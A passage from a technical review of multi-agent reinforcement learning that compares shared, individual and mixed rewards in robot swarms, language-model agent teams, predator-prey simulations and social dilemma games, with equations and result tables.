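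The second part is a search policy, which the robots learn in a separate task with stationary targets. The third part is a set of pursuit rules that Sun and colleagues wrote by hand. Each pursuer considers staying put or moving to one of the four neighbouring cells, and scores the formation that would result. The score depends on whether the pursuers enclose the target, how far they are from it on average and how evenly they surround it. If several pursuers could step into the same cell beside a target, each one sorts the free cells and the pursuers by their coordinates and matches them in that order. This lets them settle on one of several equally good arrangements even though they cannot communicate.

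In this program, rewards affect only the search policy, because the robots learn nothing else. The search rewards are as follows:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The robot finds a target | 10, to that robot only |
| The robot collides with other robots | −12 for each robot it hits |
| The robot moves before the search is over | −0.05 |

The reward for finding a target offsets the penalty for 200 moves, but it is smaller than the penalty for hitting one robot. Robots trained with these rewards learned to keep moving mostly in one direction when they saw nothing, and to turn occasionally. This took them to new parts of the grid, whereas a robot that moves at random tends to stay in the same area.

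### Rewarding the finder or the flock

Sun and colleagues also tried rewarding the finder's whole flock, meaning all the robots linked to it by sight, either directly or through a chain of other robots. They wanted to encourage flocking because they expected it to make the search more efficient. The robots gathered, but they became tangled up in small areas. Training improved markedly when only the finder received the reward, though Sun and colleagues give no figures for this comparison.

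A flock reward also differs from the shared reward of a Dec-POMDP because robots outside the flock receive nothing. This can give robots a reason to stay together even when they would find more targets separately. Suppose five robots find one target each if they search separately, but only three targets in total if they search as a flock. If every member receives 10 points for each target the flock finds, a robot earns 30 in the flock and 10 on its own. If the whole swarm shared every reward, each robot would earn 50 searching separately and 30 searching together, so they would do better to spread out.

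Sun and colleagues do not specify whether each member received the full 10 points or only an equal share of them. If the points were divided, a robot in this example would earn just 6 in the flock, and the tangling would need another explanation. Robots may have found it hard to learn from rewards that other robots had earned. Either way, the experiment is evidence for rewarding the finder rather than the flock, but it did not test a reward shared by the whole swarm.

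### Results of the pursuit experiments

The main test used 16 robots and 4 targets on a 40-by-40 grid. Sun and colleagues compared their program with three general learning methods, which had to learn the whole pursuit task. All three improve a policy using an estimate of future rewards. IPPO and MAPPO also limit how far the policy can change at each update, and MAPPO bases its estimate on information from all the robots during training.

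| Method | Targets captured | Average steps | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-part program | 100% | 108 | 0 |
| Same program with simple flocking rules for search | 88.5% | 309 | 0 |
| Actor-critic | 91% | 282 | 6.6 |
| MAPPO | 65% | 479 | 12.5 |
| IPPO | 45% | 496 | 31.1 |

The program also worked with up to 2,048 robots. It captured nearly all targets in almost every set-up on 40-by-40 and 80-by-80 grids. The exceptions were swarms of 4 or 8 robots on the larger grid, which were too small to search it in 500 steps but still captured more than 68% of the targets on average. Very dense swarms were slower. Runs averaged 338 steps with 1,024 robots on the smaller grid, where they filled 64% of the cells. Collisions occurred in 0.22% of runs on the smaller grid and 2.1% on the larger one, and involved robots following the learned search policy.

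These results show that dividing the task into parts, one of them hand-built, worked better than learning everything at once. They do not show that a POSG is a better model than a Dec-POMDP, because no method in the table used a shared reward. The three general methods all learned from the same individual rewards, which were 10 for capturing a target, 0.1 for being next to one, −12 for a collision and −0.05 for a move. Sun and colleagues also judged success by what the swarm achieved, as in a Dec-POMDP.

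The hand-built pursuit rules resemble a shared objective. Apart from the rules against collisions, a pursuer's score depends only on its group's formation, not on which member closes the circle. Members that see the same robots and agree on who belongs to the group therefore give the same formation the same score.

### Roles and leaders in systems with a joint objective

Agents can also organise themselves while working towards a common goal. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective*, trained three simulated agents to push a box past obstacles to a target position. They then measured each agent's influence by calculating how much the others' actions would change if its position or velocity changed slightly. If $g_{ij}$ is the sensitivity of agent $i$'s action to agent $j$'s state, agent $i$'s influence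 is

$$D_i = \sum_{j \ne i} \left(|g_{ji}| - |g_{ij}|\right).$$

An agent has high influence if the others respond to it more than it responds to them. In one run, the middle agent, which started directly behind the box, had the most influence for the first 12 steps, while the group pushed the box straight ahead. The agent that started on the right then led for 26 steps as they steered the box between two obstacles and to the left. The middle agent led again on the final stretch. When Chen and colleagues moved the target to the right, the agent that started on the left led during the turn. They repeated the training from six random starting points. In some cases the leader changed with the task, while in others the middle agent led throughout.

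The leader changed with the phase of the task, although nobody had assigned these roles. This is more informative than the existence of a hierarchy, which is unsurprising because the three influence values always add up to zero and one agent must rank highest unless all are equal.

It is less clear that the agents had a shared reward. They received points for moving the box towards the target, but also for pushing it, and lost points for collisions and for leaving the area. Chen and colleagues write that they designed the reward to encourage individual behaviour, and their equations give each agent its own reward. They did not test another type of reward, so the study cannot show whether the joint objective caused the changes in leadership.

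Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, used an explicit Dec-POMDP. Their swarms consist of copies of a small language model, with four copies during training. There is no leader and no assigned role. Each agent works on its own copy of the task and decides when to send messages and when to read them. Every agent receives the same reward,

$$R = S\,(1 - 0.25\,c),$$

where $S$ is 1 if at least one agent succeeds and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the fraction of the team's text allowance that it used. Any success therefore earns at least 0.75, and a team earns more if it succeeds with less text.

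In one task, the agents search a maze of 391 rooms for the exit, which could be at any of 27 dead ends. All agents see the doors in the same order, so agents with similar habits tend to search the same rooms. The trained agents divided the maze between them by announcing which branch they were taking and reporting the ones they had finished. They found the exit in 89.6% of cases, compared with 70.3% for teams that had the same reward but could not send messages.

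The agents did not come up with this division of labour entirely by themselves, because Jha and colleagues first trained them on examples of scripted explorers that claimed branches and reported dead ends. When reinforcement learning was used without these examples, the swarms solved only 13.5% of the mazes and did no better than agents trained to work alone. The number-sharing task is better evidence of self-organisation, because the agents learned to broadcast their numbers without such examples, although their instructions did include a sample broadcast.

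*Avalon-M1* (2026) also describes language-model agents that learn from one collective result, with no estimate of what each agent contributed. The agents learned their roles and hierarchy during training. However, Jha and colleagues point out that the designers built in a chief executive agent that hires specialists and organises their work.

### Tasks in which a shared reward did better

Jha and colleagues also trained swarms in which each agent earned a reward only for its own success. In the number-sharing task, a team of four succeeds if at least one agent submits a correct list of all four numbers. Swarms succeeded 1.6% of the time before training and 93.2% after training with the shared reward. With individual rewards, the success rate rose to only 12.5%, and agents stopped sharing their numbers.

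The task remained hard for larger teams even with the shared reward. If an agent receives and correctly records each teammate's number with probability $q$, independently of the others, then in a team of $N$ agents it has the complete list with probability $q^{N-1}$. For $q = 0.95$, this is 86% with four agents but only 46% with sixteen. With eight and twelve agents, swarms trained with the shared reward still did much better than the alternatives, but every method struggled with sixteen.

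In the maze, individual rewards did as well as the shared one, with success rates of 90.6% and 89.6%. Jha and colleagues explain that any agent can reach the exit alone and that reports from teammates help it do so. This gives agents a reason to read messages but not to send them, because only the first agent to reach the exit earned the individual reward, and a helpful message could let a teammate get there first. The scripted examples may partly explain the result, since both types of swarm had already learned from them to share information and solved 84.9% of the mazes before reinforcement learning began. The experiments also covered only two tasks, with one training run for each condition, so the result is weak evidence that agents with individual rewards will learn to help each other.

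Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, kept the team's total reward the same and changed only who received it. They used Overcooked, a cooking game often used to test cooperation. In one kitchen, a counter separates two chefs, and one has to pass ingredients across to the other, who cooks. Delivering a three-onion soup earns 20 points, which the chefs always split equally. Useful steps also earn smaller rewards, such as 3 points for putting an ingredient in the pot.

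When the chefs split the smaller rewards too, they scored 65.6 on average over five training runs. When each of these rewards went only to the chef who performed the step, the average was 0.4. Urgun and Gungor repeated the test with a reward function that a language model had helped to design. This function originally gave the cook 4.5 points and the supplier 1.5 for an ingredient placed in the pot. Giving all 6 points to the cook reduced the average score by 67.7, to 0.4, and the number of useful ingredients in the pot fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per game.

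The supplier still had a reason to help, since it would have received 10 points for every soup delivered. But deliveries were too rare for it to learn this without an earlier reward. Chefs that received only the delivery reward scored 0, even though they shared it. In the number-sharing task, by contrast, an agent with an individual reward had nothing to gain by helping.

### Tasks in which an individual reward did better

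Individual rewards have an advantage over a shared reward when agents can do useful work separately, because each agent gets clearer feedback. Le and Ta (2026), in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, compared the two using the same learning algorithm in Level-Based Foraging, a game in which agents collect food on a grid and sometimes have to work together to pick it up. In both scenarios they present, learning converged under a shared reward. Individual rewards can make learning faster, especially in large groups, and Le and Ta attribute the slower learning under a shared reward to credit assignment. But in tasks that require cooperation, individual rewards can lead agents to settle on policies that are worse for the group.

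They propose a method that keeps the group's total reward as the objective but uses the individual rewards as information. Suppose that agent $j$'s action cannot affect agent $i$ until $T_{ji}$ steps later. Agent $j$ then ignores any reward that agent $i$ receives before that time, because its action cannot have influenced it. If these delays are fixed, the upper bound on the number of training samples for $N$ agents falls to a fraction

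$$\frac{1}{N^2} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \gamma^{T_{ji}}$$

of the usual bound, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $T_{ii} = 0$. With ten agents, a discount factor of 0.9 and a delay of 20 steps between any two agents, the fraction is 21%. There is no saving if all agents affect each other immediately, as they might in a tightly packed swarm.

Li and Li (2026), in *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks*, found a similar advantage for individual rewards in simulated teams of drones. The drones had to complete tasks at different places, such as inspecting wind turbines, and return before their batteries ran out. A drone could finish a task alone or work on it with others. When the tasks were densely packed, individual and shared rewards did about equally well. As the area and the number of drones grew, drones with individual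 rewards succeeded more often and needed fewer steps. Even with individual rewards, however, every drone also received a collective reward once all the tasks were complete.

A shared reward sometimes gives agents enough information. *Avalon-M1* cites earlier experiments with battles from the video game StarCraft, in which agents that learned from the team's reward alone did as well as agents trained with methods that estimated each agent's contribution.

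Swarm density can also matter. Yamaguchi (2025), in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents that each earned 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 0.005 per step. They learned to reach it reliably on small, sparsely occupied grids, but as the number of agents per cell rose, the proportion of runs in which all of them arrived fell sharply towards zero. Yamaguchi did not test a shared reward, but the result suggests that comparisons at a single density may be unreliable.

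### Mixed rewards

A reward that combines an agent's own gain with the gains of others can work better than a purely individual or fully shared one. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested several mixtures in nine games in which agents see only an 11-by-11 area. The games are social dilemmas, which puts individual rewards at a disadvantage. The mixtures differ in how much an agent values another agent's point relative to its own, a ratio that runs from 0 for purely individual rewards to 1 for fully shared ones. The table shows the average results for five of the games.

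| Game | Ratio 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Ratio 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

In Coop Mining, agents can mine iron alone or work together to mine more valuable gold, and a ratio of 0.25 was enough for nearly the best result. In Gift Refinement, tokens become more valuable when an agent gives them away, and even a ratio of 0.75 produced much less than a fully shared reward. Guo and colleagues suggest that agents in this game have a particularly strong incentive to accept gifts without giving any.

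Clean Up was the clearest success for a mixed reward. Its agents earn points by picking apples, but apples grow only if some agents clean a polluted river. Selfish agents left the river dirty and earned nothing. At a ratio of 0.5, agents earned 84% more than with a fully shared reward, though results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 340. Guo and colleagues think that keeping some individual reward made it easier for agents to learn which of their actions had helped.

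The agents with a fully shared reward were already aiming for the highest group total, which is also how Guo and colleagues measured success. They could have followed the policies that earned 1,780, and would have received a higher reward for doing so. Their lower score therefore came from failing to learn those policies rather than from having the wrong objective.

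## Swarms whose members have competing interests

In most of the experiments so far, the designer was free to choose the rewards. For an animal under attack, or a drone that earns fares for its owner, the reward is fixed by the problem. Such agents form a swarm only if each of them benefits from joining.

### Prey that learn to swarm

In *Emergent Escape-based Flocking Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Phan and colleagues (2019) trained simulated fish to survive a predator. The fish learned to flock, although they received no reward for staying together. The predator picks a random target among the prey near it and chases it for a while, so a fish with others around it is less likely to be chased.

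A year later, in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Swarms*, Hahn, Phan and colleagues (2020) examined whether each fish was better off in the swarm. Ten fish and one predator move around a 40-by-40 area whose opposite edges join. The predator usually moves at the same speed as the fish but regularly speeds up for 20 steps. Each fish senses the distance, direction and heading of the predator and of its nearest neighbours, and chooses among five turning angles. It earns 1 for every step it survives and loses 1,000 when the predator catches it. Only one fish learns during training, and the others receive a copy of its policy after each episode.

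Hahn and colleagues then replaced some of the trained fish with fish that followed a simple rule of turning directly away from the predator and ignoring the other fish. The table gives the average survival time in steps. The last column averages the researchers' figures over all ten fish.

| Fish that flee alone | Survival when fleeing alone | Survival when swarming | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
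| 0 | – | 517 | 517 |
| 1 | 415 | 561 | 546 |
| 2 | 476 | 590 | 567 |
| 3 | 530 | 611 | 587 |
| 4 | 576 | 612 | 598 |
| 5 | 620 | 619 | 620 |
| 6 | 642 | 614 | 631 |
| 7 | 619 | 610 | 616 |
| 8 | 575 | 598 | 580 |
| 9 | 412 | 582 | 429 |
| 10 | 183 | – | 183 |

If all ten fish swarm, one that leaves survives for 415 steps instead of 517, so the full swarm is a Nash equilibrium. Every fish would live longer if seven fled alone and three swarmed. This is also an equilibrium, though a less certain one, since it depends on a difference of only 5 steps. The fish cannot reach this equilibrium by leaving one at a time, because a fish outside the swarm does better to return if fewer than five are outside. Hahn and colleagues conclude that a swarm may persist partly because it makes life outside it more dangerous.

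A shared reward would remove this trap. The first fish to leave loses 102 steps, but each of the other nine gains 44, so the group's average rises. If every fish received that average as its reward, fish would gain by leaving until six had gone. With a reward that mixes a fish's own survival and the group's average, the first fish would leave if the weight on the average were above about 0.78. Both models have the same predator, area and observations, but the full swarm is stable only under individual rewards.

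Whether swarming helps fish survive also depends on the size of the area. In an 80-by-80 area, fish that all fled alone clearly outlived fish that all swarmed. In a 20-by-20 area, Hahn and colleagues found an equilibrium with four fish fleeing and six swarming. Some of these results may depend on details of the simulation, such as the rule that caught fish reappear in the densest part of the swarm. Because the training method gives all the fish the same policy, they can learn to swarm together or flee separately, but cannot divide into one group that swarms and another that flees.

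*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025) did report such a division among simulated prey whose reward functions evolved over generations. One lineage formed larger groups, while another avoided predators more strongly and eventually outnumbered the first.

### Sequential social dilemmas

Hahn and colleagues compare their fish to agents in a *sequential social dilemma*, a concept from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017). Leibo and colleagues treat cooperation as a property of a whole policy, since sharing a resource or cleaning a river takes many steps, whereas earlier models such as the prisoner's dilemma treat it as a single action.

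Their definition starts with a two-player POSG and two sets of policies, one cooperative and one defecting. Let $R$ be an agent's expected total reward when both cooperate and $P$ when both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $T$ and the cooperator gets $S$. The game is a sequential social dilemma if

$$R > P, \qquad R > S, \qquad 2R > T + S,$$

and at least one of $T > R$ and $P > S$ also holds. Leibo and colleagues call the first of these two conditions greed, because an agent gains by exploiting a cooperator, and the second fear, because an agent that cooperates risks being the only one. The prisoner's dilemma meets both conditions, chicken only the first and the stag hunt only the second.

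For larger groups, researchers compare the average rewards of cooperators and defectors for each possible number of cooperators, much as the table does for the fish. But the fish do not fit the concept neatly, because neither policy is always the cooperative one. Leaving the swarm helps the group until six fish have left and harms it after that. Hahn and colleagues leave open whether swarming counts as defection.

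In Gathering, one of Leibo and colleagues' games, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other from the game. Firing earns no direct reward, but the agents learned to fire more often when apples were scarce because removing a rival left more for the shooter. With a shared reward, an apple would be worth the same whoever picked it, so this motive would disappear from the model.

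### What a shared reward leaves out

Free riding means benefiting from others' work without doing a share of it. Agents with a shared reward can also be idle, but they gain nothing at the others' expense. Their idleness is a failure to learn or coordinate, which better training might correct, whereas a free rider with an individual reward may already be doing what is best for itself.

Exploitation is also hard to detect from a group's total reward. Kong and colleagues placed one agent trained to maximise the group's reward among three selfish learners in Clean Up, the river-cleaning game. The cooperative agent did all the cleaning and got no apples, while the other three did well. The group's total was about the same when an agent using Kong and colleagues' own method replaced the cooperative agent.

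Even if every agent works for the group, the gains can be very unequal. When Kong and colleagues trained all four agents on the group's reward, only two of them collected any apples. On a measure of equality where 1 means equal shares, the group scored 0.496, close to the 0.5 it would score if two agents had equal rewards and two had none. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) likewise found that the most productive groups often left one agent with almost nothing.

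### The sharer's dilemma

Self-interested agents could reduce their conflicts by sharing what they earn, but each agent would rather leave the sharing to others. This is the problem that Belzner and colleagues call the sharer's dilemma. In their model, agent $i$ chooses an action and an amount $s_i$ to give away, which the other agents divide equally. If $r_i(\vec{a})$ is what it earns from the joint action, its final payoff is

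$$u_i = r_i(\vec{a}) - s_i + \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{j \ne i} s_j.$$

They tested this in two simulated markets. In the simpler one, each agent chooses a production level $a_i$ between 0.1 and 4 and earns

$$r_i(\vec{a}) = \frac{a_i}{\left(\sum_j a_j\right)^{\xi}},$$

where $\xi$ lies between 2 and 4. Producing more gives an agent a larger part of the market but reduces the group's total earnings.

With ten agents and $\xi = 2$, the group's total earnings are 1 divided by its total production. The group does best if every agent produces 0.1, which earns each of them 0.1. But a selfish agent does best by producing as much as all the others combined, so production rises until every agent produces the maximum of 4 and earns only 0.0025.

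Sharing can prevent this. If all agents give away everything they earn, each depends on the others' earnings and has a reason to keep its own production low. The next table shows what happens if some agents keep their earnings instead, and each agent then chooses the production level that is best for itself.

| Agents that keep their earnings | Payoff of each sharer | Payoff of each keeper | Group total |
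|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | – | 1 |
| 1 | 0.035 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.053 | 0.11 |
| 10 | – | 0.0025 | 0.025 |

Any sharer would gain by becoming a keeper, but all ten agents are far better off when everyone shares. With just two keepers, the sharers earn less than they would if nobody shared.

Belzner and colleagues let their agents learn how much to produce and share, and found the same pattern in both markets. They write that a self-interested agent has no rational way to choose between sharing and keeping its earnings, but in this ten-agent example it should always keep them. Their agents make a single decision and have no memory, so they cannot withhold gifts from agents that gave nothing before.

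### Sharing with those who help

Kong and colleagues make gifts depend on help received. In their method, each agent $i$ decides at every step how much of its reward to give to each other agent $j$:

1. It estimates its own future reward, $Q_i(\vec{a})$, from its observation and the actions that everyone has just taken.
2. It constructs a guess at what agent $j$ can see, and uses this to predict how likely agent $j$ was to choose each possible action.
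3. It calculates the average future reward it would have expected from agent $j$'s possible actions, with all other actions unchanged.
4. It compares its actual prospects with this average and gives agent $j$ the fraction

$$g_{ij} = \frac{Q_i(\vec{a}) - \sum_{a_j'} p_i(a_j')\, Q_i(a_j', \vec{a}_{-j})}{(n-1)\left(Q_i^{\max} - Q_i^{\min}\right)}.$$

Here $p_i(a_j')$ is the predicted probability of action $a_j'$, and $Q_i^{\max}$ and $Q_i^{\min}$ are agent $i$'s best and worst prospects over all of agent $j$'s possible actions. Agent $i$ gives nothing if the fraction is negative, and it keeps whatever it does not give away.

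Suppose that in a group of four, agent 1 expects a future reward of 10 if agent 4 cleans the river and 4 if agent 4 picks apples. It considers the two equally likely, so the average is 7. If agent 4 cleans, agent 1 gives it $(10 - 7)/(3 \times 6)$, or one sixth, of agent 1's reward for that step. If agent 1 had been certain that agent 4 would clean, the average would have been 10 and the gift zero, because the gift depends on how much better the help is than agent 1 expected.

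This did not happen in the experiments. In Clean Up, one agent did all the cleaning and received the largest gifts, which raised the group's equality score to 0.802. When one agent using the method played with three selfish learners, its gifts led one of them to start cleaning. An agent using the method also gave more to an agent programmed to clean than to one that only picked apples, which gives it some protection against exploitation. However, groups trained on the total reward earned more in three of the four larger games that Kong and colleagues tested.

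Other methods penalise agents for inequality, but usually require each agent to know the others' rewards. In Mohamed and colleagues' method, each agent instead estimates the others' rewards from its own, much as Kaminka's robots estimate the others' delays from their own. The agent learns which events bring it a reward, then estimates what it would have received in another agent's place. Its own reward falls if, by this estimate, it is ahead of or behind the others.

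In Clean Up, groups that used these estimates produced more than groups that knew the others' true rewards, and their worst-off agent earned more than twice as much. In Commons Harvest, where apples stop growing back if agents pick too many, groups that knew the true rewards produced the most, but nearly all the extra went to one agent. The method needs access to the other agents' observations during training. It is most accurate when the same events reward every agent, which may not be true of drones with different owners.

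### Steering towards a better equilibrium

A trainer can also leave the agents' rewards unchanged and guide them towards one of the better equilibria of their game. Lee, Lelli and colleagues (2026), in *Phi-Actor-Critic*, look for joint policies with a high total reward that are close to a correlated equilibrium, in which no agent gains by departing from the action recommended to it. They express the aim as

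$$\max_{\pi} \sum_i V_i(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad M_i(\pi) \le \delta \ \text{ for every agent } i,$$

where $M_i$ measures how much agent $i$ could gain by replacing its chosen actions with others, and $\delta$ is the amount of such regret that the trainer tolerates.

In training, the agents first explore mostly at random, because they cannot estimate what they would have gained from actions they have never tried. A central network with access to all agents' observations and actions then learns to estimate each agent's future reward and regret. The agents adjust their policies to raise the total reward. If one agent's regret exceeds the limit, the method gives that limit more weight in the next updates. After training, each agent acts on its own observations and a running record of its regret.

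Lee and colleagues tested the method on a version of Harvest, where it reached a total reward of 134, compared with 117 for MAPPO and 94 for QMIX, a method designed for teams. MAPPO divided its rewards more equally, with a Gini coefficient of 0.18 compared with 0.26 for the new method (0 means perfect equality). Limiting every agent's regret does not guarantee equal shares, because an agent with a small reward may have no better option.

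A more basic limit is that the approach chooses among equilibria, and in some games the best outcome is not an equilibrium of any kind. When two foragers meet once at a nest entrance and both yield, each could gain 1 by pushing, so capping regret below 1 rules out mutual yielding. Lee and colleagues nevertheless report that their agents learned to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma repeated for 25 steps. This may be because the method tolerates some regret and only estimates it, or because the agents did not account for how many steps remained.

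### Does sharing produce a Dec-POMDP?

Sharing rewards makes a game a Dec-POMDP only if it makes all the rewards equal. Suppose that each of $n$ agents keeps a proportion $s$ of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others, as in the contracts that Willis and colleagues study. The difference between two agents' final rewards is then

$$r_i' - r_j' = \frac{ns - 1}{n - 1}\,(r_i - r_j).$$

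This is zero for all possible rewards only when $s = 1/n$, so that every agent receives the group's mean. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) similarly concludes that a game between altruistic agents is fully cooperative only when their altruism is at an extreme level.

Agents can often cooperate without fully sharing their rewards. At the thresholds that Willis and colleagues estimated for groups of seven, about a sixth of the original differences in reward remained in Commons Harvest and an eighth in Clean Up. Agents at these thresholds did slightly better than agents with a fully shared reward. In Clean Up, one agent learned to clean full-time and got its reward from the apples that the others picked. If the six others were equally successful pickers, such a cleaner would earn about 86% as much as each of them at the game's threshold, $s = 0.25$.

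Kong and colleagues' gifts move the game even less clearly towards a Dec-POMDP. They preserve the group's total reward, but they change at every step and each depends on the giver's own estimates. Lee and colleagues' method does not change the rewards. It has the same objective as a Dec-POMDP, but it also needs every agent's individual reward to calculate regret.

### Who could impose sharing

An engineer who owns every robot can give them all a shared reward, but independent agents need a binding agreement to share rewards. Willis and colleagues suggest that fishing nations could exchange part of their profits to discourage overfishing, but no higher authority could order them to do so. In an earlier paper, Willis and colleagues list possible ways to enforce such agreements: courts, contracts that run automatically as computer code, and programs that inspect each other before acting.

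Agents willing to sign a contract may still disagree about its terms. Willis and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma in which one player's rewards are three times as large, so that mutual cooperation earns 9 for one and 3 for the other. One contract that secures cooperation leaves both with 6, while another leaves them with 8 and 4. The first treats the players equally, but the player who brings in more can reasonably object to it. The total is 12 under both, so a reward based on the total favours neither contract.

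*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compares several arrangements using agents based on six language models. Its prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as the two foragers' meeting at the nest entrance. Without any of these arrangements, the agents consistently defected in this game and three other social dilemmas. Contracts and mediators were the most effective remedies. Repeated play also helped, but much less when agents kept meeting new partners.

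At the nest entrance, a contract could require a forager that pushes past a yielding one to transfer 1.2 of its reward to the other. The pusher would then get 1.8 and the yielder 1.2, the same rewards as with a weight of 0.8 on the group's mean, so both would yield. A mediator could instead offer to act for any forager that asks. It would announce in advance that it will yield for both if both ask, and push for one that asks alone. If both ask, each gets 2. If either refuses and pushes, both get 1, so neither has a reason to refuse.

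Each arrangement gives someone power over the group. A contract needs an enforcer, and a mediator chooses the agents' actions during the game. A swarm with a mediator therefore has the kind of outside controller that the definition of self-organisation excludes. Reputation fits that definition more naturally because it can spread through the members' own encounters. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) proposes agents that learn from their own rewards, without hand-written rules, both how to judge others and how to act on those judgements. However, reputation, like repeated play, requires members to recognise one another.
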